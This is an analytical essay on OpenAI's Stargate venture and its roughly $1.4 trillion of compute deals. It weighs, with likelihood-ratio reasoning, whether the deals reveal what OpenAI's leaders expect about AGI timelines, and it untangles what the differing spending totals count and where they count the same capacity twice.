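# Stargate and OpenAI's trillion-dollar compute commitments as evidence about AI timelines

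## What Stargate is, and how a compute commitment could reveal beliefs about AI dates

Stargate is a venture to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an AI investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI later used the name for much of its wider data center program. It also signed contracts for chips and cloud services, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the total at about $1.4 trillion.

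Some observers take sums of this size as proof that OpenAI's leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, within a few years. They reason that nobody would promise so much money without expecting something enormous soon. Whether this argument holds depends on what OpenAI promised, when the computers arrive, who pays for them in the meantime, and whether a company with more ordinary expectations would have signed the same contracts.

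### The announcement of January 21, 2025

President Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House on his first full day back in office, alongside Altman, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son and Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison. The companies' joint release, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (SoftBank, 2025), describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and will begin deploying $100 billion "immediately".

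SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were the first shareholders. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. The release also lists the chip designers Arm and Nvidia, along with Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, as "technology partners". *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* reports that, in practice, SoftBank would find the money, Oracle would supply the hardware and software, and OpenAI would receive the processing power. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Nolan (2025), in *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*, explains that this arrangement ended the day Stargate was announced, but Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity.

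The $500 billion was a plan. Son called it "a goal" in remarks transcribed by The Singju Post, and the release says the partners were still choosing sites and finalizing "definitive agreements". Trump was less careful and spoke of $500 billion "at least". Elon Musk soon cast doubt on the size of the investment, according to CBS News' *Trump announces up to $500 billion in private sector AI infrastructure investment* (2025).

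Son said he thought AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would follow. Altman called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and was glad "for AGI to get built here". The release ends by calling the project "critical on the path" to developing AI, and AGI in particular, for everyone's benefit. Ellison talked about electronic health records and cancer vaccines and did not mention AGI.

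None of the three men gave a year for AGI in his opening statement. The only period they named was four years for the spending, which Son matched to Trump's term. It is easy to confuse this spending period with a date for AGI. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported the plan for up to 20 data centers in four years, quoted Trump's remark that the result would be "very special", and suggested that this might mean artificial superintelligence.

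The joint venture itself did little. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the venture had still not closed a data center deal later in 2025. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, citing The Information, reports that it had hired no staff more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI instead made large deals directly with Oracle and others, and it now describes Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy", as quoted in EMSNow's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. "Compute" means the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. A compute commitment here is any announced undertaking to buy, rent or build such capacity, whether or not it is legally binding.

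### From an empty field to a monthly rent

OpenAI mostly rents its data centers. It spent much of 2025 trying to build its own but could not borrow on competitive terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Other companies therefore own most of what headlines call OpenAI's data centers. Large data centers are usually measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, because power limits how many chips a site can run more than floor space does. One gigawatt would supply roughly 900,000 homes, based on a comparison in TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*.

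The first things to secure are land, electricity and the shell, meaning the building without its computers. At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, the developer Crusoe is building the campus. The asset manager Blue Owl and an investment fund, Primary Digital Infrastructure, own part of it. Siegler quotes a report in The Information that JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion for the first phase and then another $7 billion, for eight buildings at $1.4 billion each. With other debt and equity, Crusoe and Blue Owl raised about $15 billion, according to Notebookcheck. Oracle then leased the whole site for 15 years. (In November 2026 Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete".)

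Supplying a data center with electricity can require building a power plant. In August 2026 OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. SB Energy plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for the campus (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The 10 gigawatts in that headline are new generating capacity. OpenAI's figure for the campus is about 8 "IT gigawatts", a unit that counts only the power reaching the computers. Announcements use both units, often without labeling them.

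The chips cost more than everything around them. Oracle agreed to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors for Abilene for roughly $40 billion. The site should draw up to 1.2 gigawatts, so the chips come to about $33 billion per gigawatt and the money raised for the site to about $12.5 billion per gigawatt. These figures are close to those in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It gives a general estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computer hardware. Other estimates differ widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

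Chips also go out of date much sooner than buildings. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, NVIDIA expects the Ohio site to go through several generations of hardware over 20 years. For the first 4.25 gigawatts, each generation would be worth $150–200 billion to the company, or about $35–47 billion per gigawatt. A 20-year lease on a site is therefore a much smaller commitment than 20 years of up-to-date computing. The lease's length reflects how long buildings and power lines last, so it is weak evidence of when anyone expects AGI.

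OpenAI pays rent at the end of the chain, and at Abilene it rents the chips from Oracle. The best public guide to the price is a separate, larger contract with Oracle, worth $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts and starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* gives its length as about five years. Spread evenly, that is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, or $67 billion per gigawatt over the term. Oracle has to cover the hardware, site, electricity, staff and interest out of this before it makes a profit. The rent on a running gigawatt is probably higher than the average, since all 4.5 gigawatts are unlikely to start up on the same day.

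The timing of OpenAI's payments matters as much as their size. For the Ohio campus, OpenAI (2026) says it will begin paying "only as completed capacity becomes available", with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028 and the last of the capacity in 2032. SB Energy and its backers carry the cost until capacity is available. Nvidia has also promised to cover part of the loss if OpenAI fails to pay. StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus* puts this backstop at no more than $105 billion.

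This makes it harder to infer beliefs about AI timelines from spending. The money at risk in the early years belongs largely to developers, banks, Oracle and Nvidia, and none of them needs a view about AGI. A bank that lends against a 15-year lease needs the tenant to keep paying or, if OpenAI fails, someone else to want the building. OpenAI itself is committing to future payments, which it says it will meet from revenue and capital raised from investors.

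### What the computers are for

These data centers are used for training and inference, and the same site can do both. Training makes a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model does well on its data and tasks. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to test a researcher's idea. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and says it is renting in Ohio to meet its long-term needs for "frontier training" and growing demand for its products.

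Whether compute is meant for training or inference affects what a commitment reveals about the buyer's AI timelines. A leader who wants a gigawatt for one giant training run may believe that the run will produce something close to AGI, while one who wants it for inference may simply expect more customers. Contracts rarely specify the split between the two uses, and OpenAI can change it after the computers are running.

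Three terms describe what the training might lead to:

- **AGI**, in OpenAI's charter, means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Others use the term differently, and Fortune (2025) pointed out the day after the Stargate announcement that it has no agreed definition.
- **Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Son presented it as the stage after AGI.
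- **Transformative AI** is AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition concerns effects, so it leaves open how the system works or whether it resembles a human mind.

A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will reach one of these levels. The same person can have a short timeline for one level and a long timeline for another. For example, someone might expect AGI by 2029 but think that companies, regulators and power grids will need another ten years to adapt before the economy changes as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. So evidence that OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon would be poor evidence that they also expect an economic change of that size soon.

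### A test for the inference

Suppose OpenAI's leaders hold one of two views. On the first, AGI will arrive soon, say by 2030. On the second, AGI is a good deal further off, but demand for AI products will grow very fast for years. A compute commitment is evidence for the first view only if leaders who hold it are more likely to make that commitment than leaders who hold the second. Statisticians call the comparison a likelihood ratio:

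likelihood ratio = (chance of the commitment if leaders expect AGI soon) ÷ (chance of the commitment if they expect only fast growth)

If the ratio is 1, the commitment is not evidence about which view the leaders hold. A ratio above 1 makes it evidence that they expect short timelines, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence against that. An observer's updated odds are the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by the ratio.

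The numbers in this example are invented. An observer is 30% confident that the leaders expect AGI soon, which is odds of 3 to 7. The observer thinks leaders with that view would sign a certain contract 60% of the time, and leaders who expect only fast growth would sign it 40% of the time. If the leaders sign, the observer multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. The odds become 4.5 to 7, and the observer's confidence rises to about 39%. If leaders who expect only fast growth would sign just 6% of the time, the multiplier would be 10 and confidence would rise from 30% to about 81%.

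Most of the argument is therefore about the denominator, or how often a company would sign the same contracts for reasons other than expecting AGI soon, such as securing scarce supply or impressing investors. People who cite Stargate as proof of short timelines usually explain why a believer in imminent AGI would want so many data centers, which is easy to accept. The size of the commitment does not settle how likely the other reasons are. If a fast-growing company that did not expect AGI soon would also want $300 billion of computing, the ratio could still be close to 1.

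The test can also be applied to particular features of a contract, since some will distinguish the two views better than others. A press release that costs nothing to issue should barely change anyone's mind. A binding promise to pay a large premium for delivery in 2027 instead of 2029 would be stronger evidence, because a company that expects steady growth has less reason to pay extra for early delivery.

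The deals are not independent evidence, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied. Ten contracts with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 58 if they were independent, which would be strong evidence. But one forecast of demand, right or wrong, could be behind all ten, and then the tenth contract would add little to the first.

And the test concerns beliefs only. Even a very high ratio would show what OpenAI's leaders expect, and they could be wrong.

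### Why late deliveries are hard to read

On the simplest reading, the late Ohio deliveries are evidence against short timelines, because a company that expected AGI in 2028 would seem to have little reason to rent computers that arrive in 2032.

The computers might become more valuable once AGI exists, rather than losing their purpose as this reading assumes. An AGI would still need hardware to run on, and if one system could do the work of an engineer or an accountant, each additional gigawatt would let its owner run more of them. A leader who expected AGI in 2028 could then want the 2032 capacity more than a leader who expected only better chatbots. OpenAI's descriptions of Stargate fit both views. The January 2025 release described it as part of the path to AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described it as the compute needed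 to "deliver the benefits of AGI", which suggests capacity for running such systems as well as for creating them.

But advanced AI might design better chips or find ways to run models on far less hardware, and the price of computing could then collapse. A leader who expected that would avoid long contracts at today's prices, or insist on a right to cancel. The value of compute after AGI depends on whether demand for AI work grows faster than the cost of supplying it falls, and nobody has observed an economy with AGI. So a delivery in 2032 is consistent with expecting AGI in 2028, and also with expecting AGI in 2045, with plenty of paying customers before then. The date alone could give a likelihood ratio above or below 1.

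## How the commitments grew during 2025 and what set off each step

OpenAI came to describe the $500 billion plan of January 2025 as a commitment to 10 gigawatts. By the end of October, Altman put the total at about 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion. If a new view of AGI drove this growth, the change of view should have come before the deals. Dates can so rule out some explanations, but they can't prove that any one event caused a deal.

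These were the main steps after January:

| Date in 2025 | Partner | Announced size | Purpose in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, May and September 25 | CoreWeave | Up to $11.9 billion, then $4 billion and $6.5 billion more | Training OpenAI's next models (September) |
| July 22 | Oracle | 4.5 GW, later priced at over $300 billion | US jobs and AI leadership; OpenAI's growing compute needs |
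| September 22 | Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Training and running models "on the path to deploying superintelligence" |
| September 23 | Oracle and SoftBank | Five US sites | Fulfilling the January plan; wider access to AI; new breakthroughs |
| October 6 | AMD | 6 GW | Growing demand for AI |
| October 13 | Broadcom | 10 GW | "Surging global demand"; chips designed around OpenAI's own models |
| October 28 | Microsoft | $250 billion | None given for the purchase itself |
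| November 3 | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Running ChatGPT, training models and expanding AI agents |

### CoreWeave and Oracle, March to July

OpenAI was short of computing power before it signed any of these deals. In October 2024 Altman complained on Reddit that the shortage had delayed products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. The company was already interested in 5-gigawatt data centers, and Fortune (2024) called its demand for power the biggest any tech company had yet expressed.

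In January, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity and kept only a right of first refusal. It also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, "primarily for research and training of models", and disclosed that OpenAI had made a large new commitment to its Azure cloud service (Microsoft, 2025). GeekWire concluded that the change allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate.

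CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI computing, announced its first contract with OpenAI in March. In May it announced an expansion worth up to $4 billion, which *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) described only as additional cloud capacity. Another expansion in September brought the total to about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave (2025) said the September contract would power the training of OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models", which put training first more clearly than any other partner's announcement did.

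The Oracle contract was more than ten times as large. It first became public in June, when Oracle disclosed a cloud agreement worth over $30 billion a year from 2027 with an unnamed customer, according to Oninvest's *Oracle signs one of the largest cloud contracts in history with OpenAI*. On July 22, OpenAI announced 4.5 gigawatts of capacity with Oracle but gave no price. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) opens with jobs, "reindustrialization" and American leadership in AI, and mentions the company's "continually expanding compute needs" only further down.

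The Wall Street Journal reported the $300 billion price on September 10, and OpenAI confirmed later that month that it exceeded $300 billion. The July and September headlines are therefore about the same agreement. Spread over five years, $300 billion averages $60 billion a year, twice the figure Oracle disclosed in June. Either the payments rise steeply after the first year or the contract grew over the summer.

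The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ* reports, citing the Journal, that the contract was meant to relieve computing shortages that had slowed the development of new models. But the contract starts in 2027, too late to relieve a shortage in 2025, so OpenAI must have also expected to need far more computing two years later.

The July announcement came just after the Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate was scaling back its near-term plans, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to develop 4.5 more gigawatts* (2025) notes. OpenAI may have publicized the deal then to counter that report, but the report doesn't explain why OpenAI made the deal, because Oracle had disclosed the contract weeks earlier. The same caution applies to the rest of the chronology, because most of the dates are those of announcements and the negotiations began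 earlier.

### Twenty-six gigawatts in three weeks

Before the last full week of September, OpenAI had contracts for around 8 gigawatts by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* (Gardizy, 2025). Between September 22 and October 13, it announced deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for 26 gigawatts of chips. These gigawatts partly overlap with those from Oracle and other cloud companies, because the chips need data centers to house them. Still, most of the rise in the headline total happened in these three weeks, so a good explanation of the growth has to account for that timing.

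The Nvidia agreement came first, as a letter of intent. OpenAI (2025) planned to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the systems came into service. This was the only one of the announcements in which OpenAI described the hardware as a step toward superintelligence. OpenAI also mentioned its 700 million weekly users in the same announcement.

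The next day OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank held a press event at Abilene and presented five new sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest. The sites added less capacity than their number suggests, because three were for Oracle's part of the program, which OpenAI had announced in July. OpenAI (2025) put the planned total at nearly 7 gigawatts, compared with just over 5 in July. As in July, the partners were facing criticism. In August, SoftBank's finance chief had acknowledged Stargate's difficulties, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025).

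Altman gave reporters and employees different reasons that day. He told reporters at the site that everything under construction "still won't be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT". In a note to staff, which the journalist Alex Heath obtained, he wrote that a new industrial compute team would supply computing "to power us through ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He also set a goal of 250 gigawatts by 2033. *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (Goldman, 2025) reports both statements. Altman also wrote to his team that week, according to Gardizy, "We are in a compute competition against better-resourced companies."

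The note links the build-out to superintelligence more clearly than anything else from 2025. Altman wrote it for employees, so he may have been more candid than in a press release, but he also had an interest in motivating them. He set a capacity target for 2033 but gave no year for superintelligence.

OpenAI gave more ordinary reasons for the two October chip deals. In announcing their deal, OpenAI and AMD said they were building infrastructure to meet the world's growing demand for AI (OpenAI, 2025). AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares on set terms. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

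The Broadcom deal covers processors that OpenAI will design itself, with deployment from late 2026 to the end of 2029. OpenAI (2025) expected the hardware to meet "surging global demand for AI" and to benefit from what the company had learned by building models. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called the collaboration a "pivotal moment in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not mention AGI in their statements, and the rest of the announcement mentions it only as part of OpenAI's mission.

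### The restructuring and the $1.4 trillion total

On October 28, OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025).

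OpenAI listed this purchase among the terms of a wide-ranging settlement and did not justify it with a forecast of demand. Part of the $250 billion may therefore have been a concession to win Microsoft's consent to the restructuring. If that inference is right, the purchase is weaker evidence of how much computing OpenAI's leaders thought they would need.

Altman gave the total of about 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion on a livestream that day. Seetharaman (2025), in *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, notes that the agreement had just removed limits on how OpenAI could raise money. The restructuring probably made the plans easier to finance. But OpenAI had already announced the Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals, so the restructuring could have prompted them only if the company had been counting on it.

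Six days later OpenAI announced its contract with Amazon. Thurrott's *OpenAI in $38 Billion Deal with Amazon AWS* credits the new Microsoft agreement with making the deal possible. The dates fit, but OpenAI had already bought capacity from CoreWeave and Oracle while Microsoft held its right of first refusal. The end of that right may have made a deal with one of Microsoft's main cloud rivals easier without being strictly necessary. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) didn't mention Microsoft's rights and cited "unprecedented demand for computing power".

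Altman explained the timing of the whole program in a post on November 6, after a public argument over whether OpenAI wanted government guarantees. He wrote that large projects take years to build and that too little computing was a bigger and likelier risk for OpenAI than too much. CIOL (2025) reports that he cited delayed features and limits on customers' use as evidence. He now spread the $1.4 trillion over eight years. He also expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*.

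### Which triggers fit the dates

OpenAI most consistently cited a shortage of computing power as the reason for its commitments. The shortage was real, and it persisted even as capacity grew rapidly. Altman told staff in September that capacity would rise from about 230 megawatts at the start of 2025 to more than 2 gigawatts by the end of the year, though Gardizy dates the 230-megawatt figure to the start of 2024. Gardizy also reports that OpenAI's rising need for servers surprised even Nvidia executives.

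A shortage that lasted from October 2024 to November 2025 explains why OpenAI kept buying, but it explains less well why the total jumped in one three-week period. It best explains the Amazon deal, because OpenAI could start using that capacity at once and expected to have all of it by the end of 2026. The chip deals would bring nothing before the second half of 2026.

New products added to the pressure for more compute, but the best-documented surprise in demand came too late to explain most of the deals. OpenAI launched its video app Sora at the end of September, and Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that people were generating far more video per user than the company had expected. By then OpenAI had already signed with Oracle and announced its plans with Nvidia. The six-gigawatt AMD deal followed within a week of the launch, which left little time for Sora to have prompted it.

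Another possible trigger is the spread of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering and so use more inference. Altman had laid out the underlying economics in a February essay, "Three Observations". He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

Under this rule, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the computing, two steps take a hundred times. Altman counted inference among these resources, so a company could want many more data centers to let its models think longer, even if it never trained a larger model.

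Some later evidence also supports this explanation. In November, Fortune (2025) described the build-out as part of OpenAI's shift from making models to running them. On the October 28 livestream, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, talked of using entire data centers for the hardest problems, according to a secondhand summary by Aigazine. But OpenAI did not name reasoning models as the cause of any deal. It came closest in the Amazon announcement, which mentions computing for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Altman published his rule before all of these contracts, so it gives a motive for buying more computing but doesn't explain why the largest deals came in the autumn.

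Competition with other companies is a better-supported reason, mostly because of what Altman wrote to staff. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July that his company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to create superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). His announcement came too late to set off the Oracle contract, which Oracle had disclosed in June, but early enough to influence the deals of September and October. OpenAI did not name Meta or any other rival as a reason for a deal, so the connection to Zuckerberg's announcement is a guess based on the dates.

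OpenAI later made the competitive argument openly to investors. In an April 2026 memo, it estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4, according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* gives the memo's subject line as "Compute is the ballgame." The memo is weaker evidence of motive than what Altman told his staff at the time, because it was written afterward to attract investors.

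New capital is harder to separate from the deals because some of it came with them. Nvidia's proposed investment and AMD's warrant each rewarded OpenAI for deploying that supplier's chips, so OpenAI had a reason to announce large numbers of gigawatts regardless of any forecast about AGI. It also announced the deals before it had raised all the money for them. In an October interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, Altman said he expected revenue to pay for the deals and that OpenAI was still working on ways to help its partners with financing in the meantime.

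The suppliers had their own reason to announce deals quickly. Oracle's shares rose more than 42% on September 10, after it reported $317 billion of new future contract revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nvidia's letter of intent followed twelve days later. Peter Hoeschele, who leads OpenAI's Stargate team, told Fortune that Brockman was good at "making partners want to get to announcements". Oracle's gain can only have helped Brockman do this, although nobody at OpenAI named it as a trigger.

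Altman's account makes a sudden trigger for the autumn contracts unlikely. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that OpenAI had followed a written strategy for two and a half years and had been thinking about the infrastructure "for a long time". He also spoke of a "new set of deals" that would make sense once it was complete. If so, the contracts were parts of one plan, and their dates depended on when suppliers and financing were ready. Altman has an obvious reason to make a rush of deals look planned, but OpenAI was already interested in 5-gigawatt sites a year earlier, which gives his account some support.

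### Whether a change in AGI expectations came first

OpenAI's deal announcements, Altman's essays and the Stratechery interview contain no evidence that any step in 2025 followed a stated change in when OpenAI expected AGI. Three statements might be mistaken for such a change.

In June, the month Oracle disclosed its contract, Altman wrote in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". In a February essay, he had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His language had become bolder, but he gave no year for AGI in either essay, so it is unclear whether his estimate had also changed. OpenAI did not mention AGI when it announced the Oracle deal in July.

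Altman came closer to a direct link in the Stratechery interview, where he named a change in his expectations as a cause of the spending. He said he had "never been more optimistic" about OpenAI's research, "and that's why we're trying to make such big bets" on infrastructure for its products. But he did not say what the research would produce or when. His optimism could have been about AGI, or about models good enough to bring in many more paying customers. Just before this, he had described how "brutally difficult" it was to serve existing demand.

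On October 28, alongside the $1.4 trillion total, OpenAI published a goal of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the company was comfortable with the total because it expected its models' abilities and its revenue to grow. He thus linked the commitments to capability, but every deal in the table except Amazon's was already public or was announced that day. OpenAI described the 2028 date as an internal goal, so its leaders may have held it before signing some of the contracts. They did not say when they adopted it or whether it replaced a later date.

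OpenAI did not announce a change in its AGI timeline, which is evidence against the claim that its commitments tripled because AGI suddenly looked closer. It is much weaker evidence against the view that OpenAI's leaders had expected AGI soon all along. Someone with a short and steady timeline would have no revision to announce, and would still buy more computing whenever suppliers and money became available. Someone who expected only fast growth in demand would also buy more. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that "our strategy has not changed because the reality has not changed", and again gave growing demand as the reason to build more.

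## Working out what the headline totals count

Between October 2025 and November 2026, estimates of OpenAI's computing bill ranged from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the totals include and the year they end.

| Total | Who gave it | Period | What it covers | Kind of figure | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Altman, October–November 2025 | Eight years | Owning and running 30 GW | Mix of contracts and plans | $175 billion |
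| $600 billion | OpenAI to investors, February 2026 | Through 2030 | Compute | Target | $120 billion |
| $750 billion | Unnamed sources, July 2026 | Through 2030 | Compute | Forecast | $150 billion |
| $856 billion | OpenAI presentation from July 2026, reported in September | 2026–2030 | Compute and infrastructure | Forecast | $171 billion |
| $614 billion | Bernstein, November 2026 | Through 2030 | Disclosed compute deals | Outside estimate | $123 billion |

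For the totals "through 2030", the yearly averages are calculated with 2026 as the first year. Only Altman's total came with a number of gigawatts, so only his converts directly into a price per gigawatt, about $47 billion.

### What Altman's $1.4 trillion measured

On the October livestream, Altman presented the sum as the price of developing 30 gigawatts. The next day he called it a "total cost of ownership", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*. That term normally means the purchase price of equipment plus the cost of running it over its life. *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion* (Bort, 2025) reported that he described the sum as "commitments" in his November 6 post.

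These descriptions aren't equivalent, because OpenAI rents most of its computing and other companies own it. Seetharaman put the capital cost of a gigawatt at more than $40 billion, which leaves less than $7 billion of Altman's $47 billion for electricity, staff and repairs. Altman's figure seems to cover about five years, since he spoke on the livestream of the "five-year lifecycle of that equipment" (quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*).

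Five years of rent costs more than that. Oracle's $300 billion contract averages $67 billion per gigawatt, and 30 gigawatts at that price would come to $2 trillion. So the $1.4 trillion looks more like the cost of building and running the capacity than the rent OpenAI would pay for it. (Altman may also have expected later gigawatts to be cheaper, or left out rent due after the eight years.)

Citi reached a similar total from construction costs. It assumed $50 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, energy infrastructure and buildings, and estimated that OpenAI's capital spending would reach $1.3 trillion by 2030, according to a post on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki. At that cost, $1.3 trillion would build 26 gigawatts, the combined size of the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals. Much of this spending would appear in the accounts of Oracle and other owners rather than OpenAI's.

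Signed contracts with public prices come to much less than the headline totals. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI at face value, with capped contracts counted at their maximum. Contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon make up $688 billion of this, and those with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras make up the other $42.4 billion. The total therefore includes nothing for the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom chip deals.

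A year after Altman gave his total, contracts with public prices came to about half of it, even though OpenAI had since added $100 billion to its Amazon contract. The other half must have been deals without a public price, undisclosed contracts, and plans. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data center capacity, in case future products brought unforeseen demand.

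### Counting the same gigawatt twice

Suppose Oracle supplies OpenAI with one gigawatt at roughly the prices of the Abilene site and the later Oracle contract:

- Oracle buys chips for $33 billion.
- The developers raise $12.5 billion for the land, building and power.
- OpenAI signs a five-year contract to rent the running computers for $67 billion.

OpenAI pays only the $67 billion in rent, which Oracle uses to recover what it spent on the chips and the site. But three press releases could announce these sums separately, and a reader who added them up would get $112.5 billion. Power can be double-counted in the same way. If Nvidia announces a gigawatt of chips and Oracle announces a gigawatt of hosting for them, OpenAI still gets one gigawatt.

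If OpenAI buys the chips itself and rents only the building, the dollar values of the chip purchase and the lease can be added together. The gigawatts should still be counted only once, because both deals cover the same capacity. Totaling the deals therefore requires knowing who owns the chips at each site, which OpenAI's announcements often leave out.

Altman's total of 30 gigawatts probably excludes some of this overlap. The three chip deals come to 26 gigawatts, and OpenAI already had contracts for about 8 gigawatts before it announced them, which adds up to 34. Altman did not publish a breakdown of the $1.4 trillion, but the investor site Longport lists the AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle deals as parts of it, so the total covers both chips and data centers to house them.

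Double counting can produce almost the same dollar total. When Altman spoke on October 28, OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave came to about $572 billion. The 26 gigawatts of chips, at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt for hardware, add $780 billion, for a total of $1.35 trillion. This sum counts chips twice if they are in data centers that OpenAI rents with the chips included. The near match could be a coincidence, because 30 gigawatts at $47 billion each gives $1.4 trillion without double counting.

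Including Nvidia's planned investment of up to $100 billion in a list of what OpenAI owes is a different error, because the money would go to OpenAI. OpenAI might spend it on Nvidia's chips, but those chips would already be in the list.

Industry-wide totals partly overlap with OpenAI's commitments. Morgan Stanley found that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon had committed $1.1 trillion to data center leases that had not yet begun, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Together with Nvidia and Broadcom, they had also agreed to buy $1.7 trillion of chips, memory, networking gear and other supplies. Some of those leases and chips are for OpenAI, so adding OpenAI's contracts to its suppliers' commitments would count that capacity twice.

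AIStockWire avoids part of the problem by listing leases separately, since a tenant often resells leased space as cloud computing. This choice makes a large difference to the totals. The ledger lists $671.5 billion of contracts for Anthropic, while Anthropic's stock market filing gives about $900.9 billion, including $451.2 billion for leases that had not started and some contracts signed after September. OpenAI has not published such a filing, so outsiders have to piece its total together from suppliers' filings and press releases.

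### Whether OpenAI cut its plans in February 2026

In a February 2026 report republished by CGTN, Reuters cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was giving investors a target of roughly $600 billion in "total compute spend through 2030". *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) contrasted this target with the earlier commitment of more than $1.4 trillion. Taken at face value, the two figures amount to a 57% cut in OpenAI's plans.

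The shorter period could account for the whole difference. Suppose OpenAI's spending rises by the same amount every year from 2026 to 2033, so that it spends one unit in the first year, two in the second and eight in the last. That makes 36 units in total, of which 15 fall in the first five years:

$1.4 trillion × 15 ÷ 36 ≈ $583 billion by the end of 2030

The even rise is an invented assumption, but it shows that OpenAI could have given investors the $600 billion figure without dropping any of its commitments. Spending would then have to reach about $311 billion in 2033.

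The new figure may also have covered fewer kinds of spending. According to the Chinese news report *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (史, 2026), the $1.4 trillion was for AI-related infrastructure from 2025 to 2033, while the $600 billion was for compute only. Because OpenAI rents most of its compute, the $600 billion is presumably mainly cloud bills, which already include the supplier's costs for chips, buildings and power. It may exclude spending on OpenAI's own sites.

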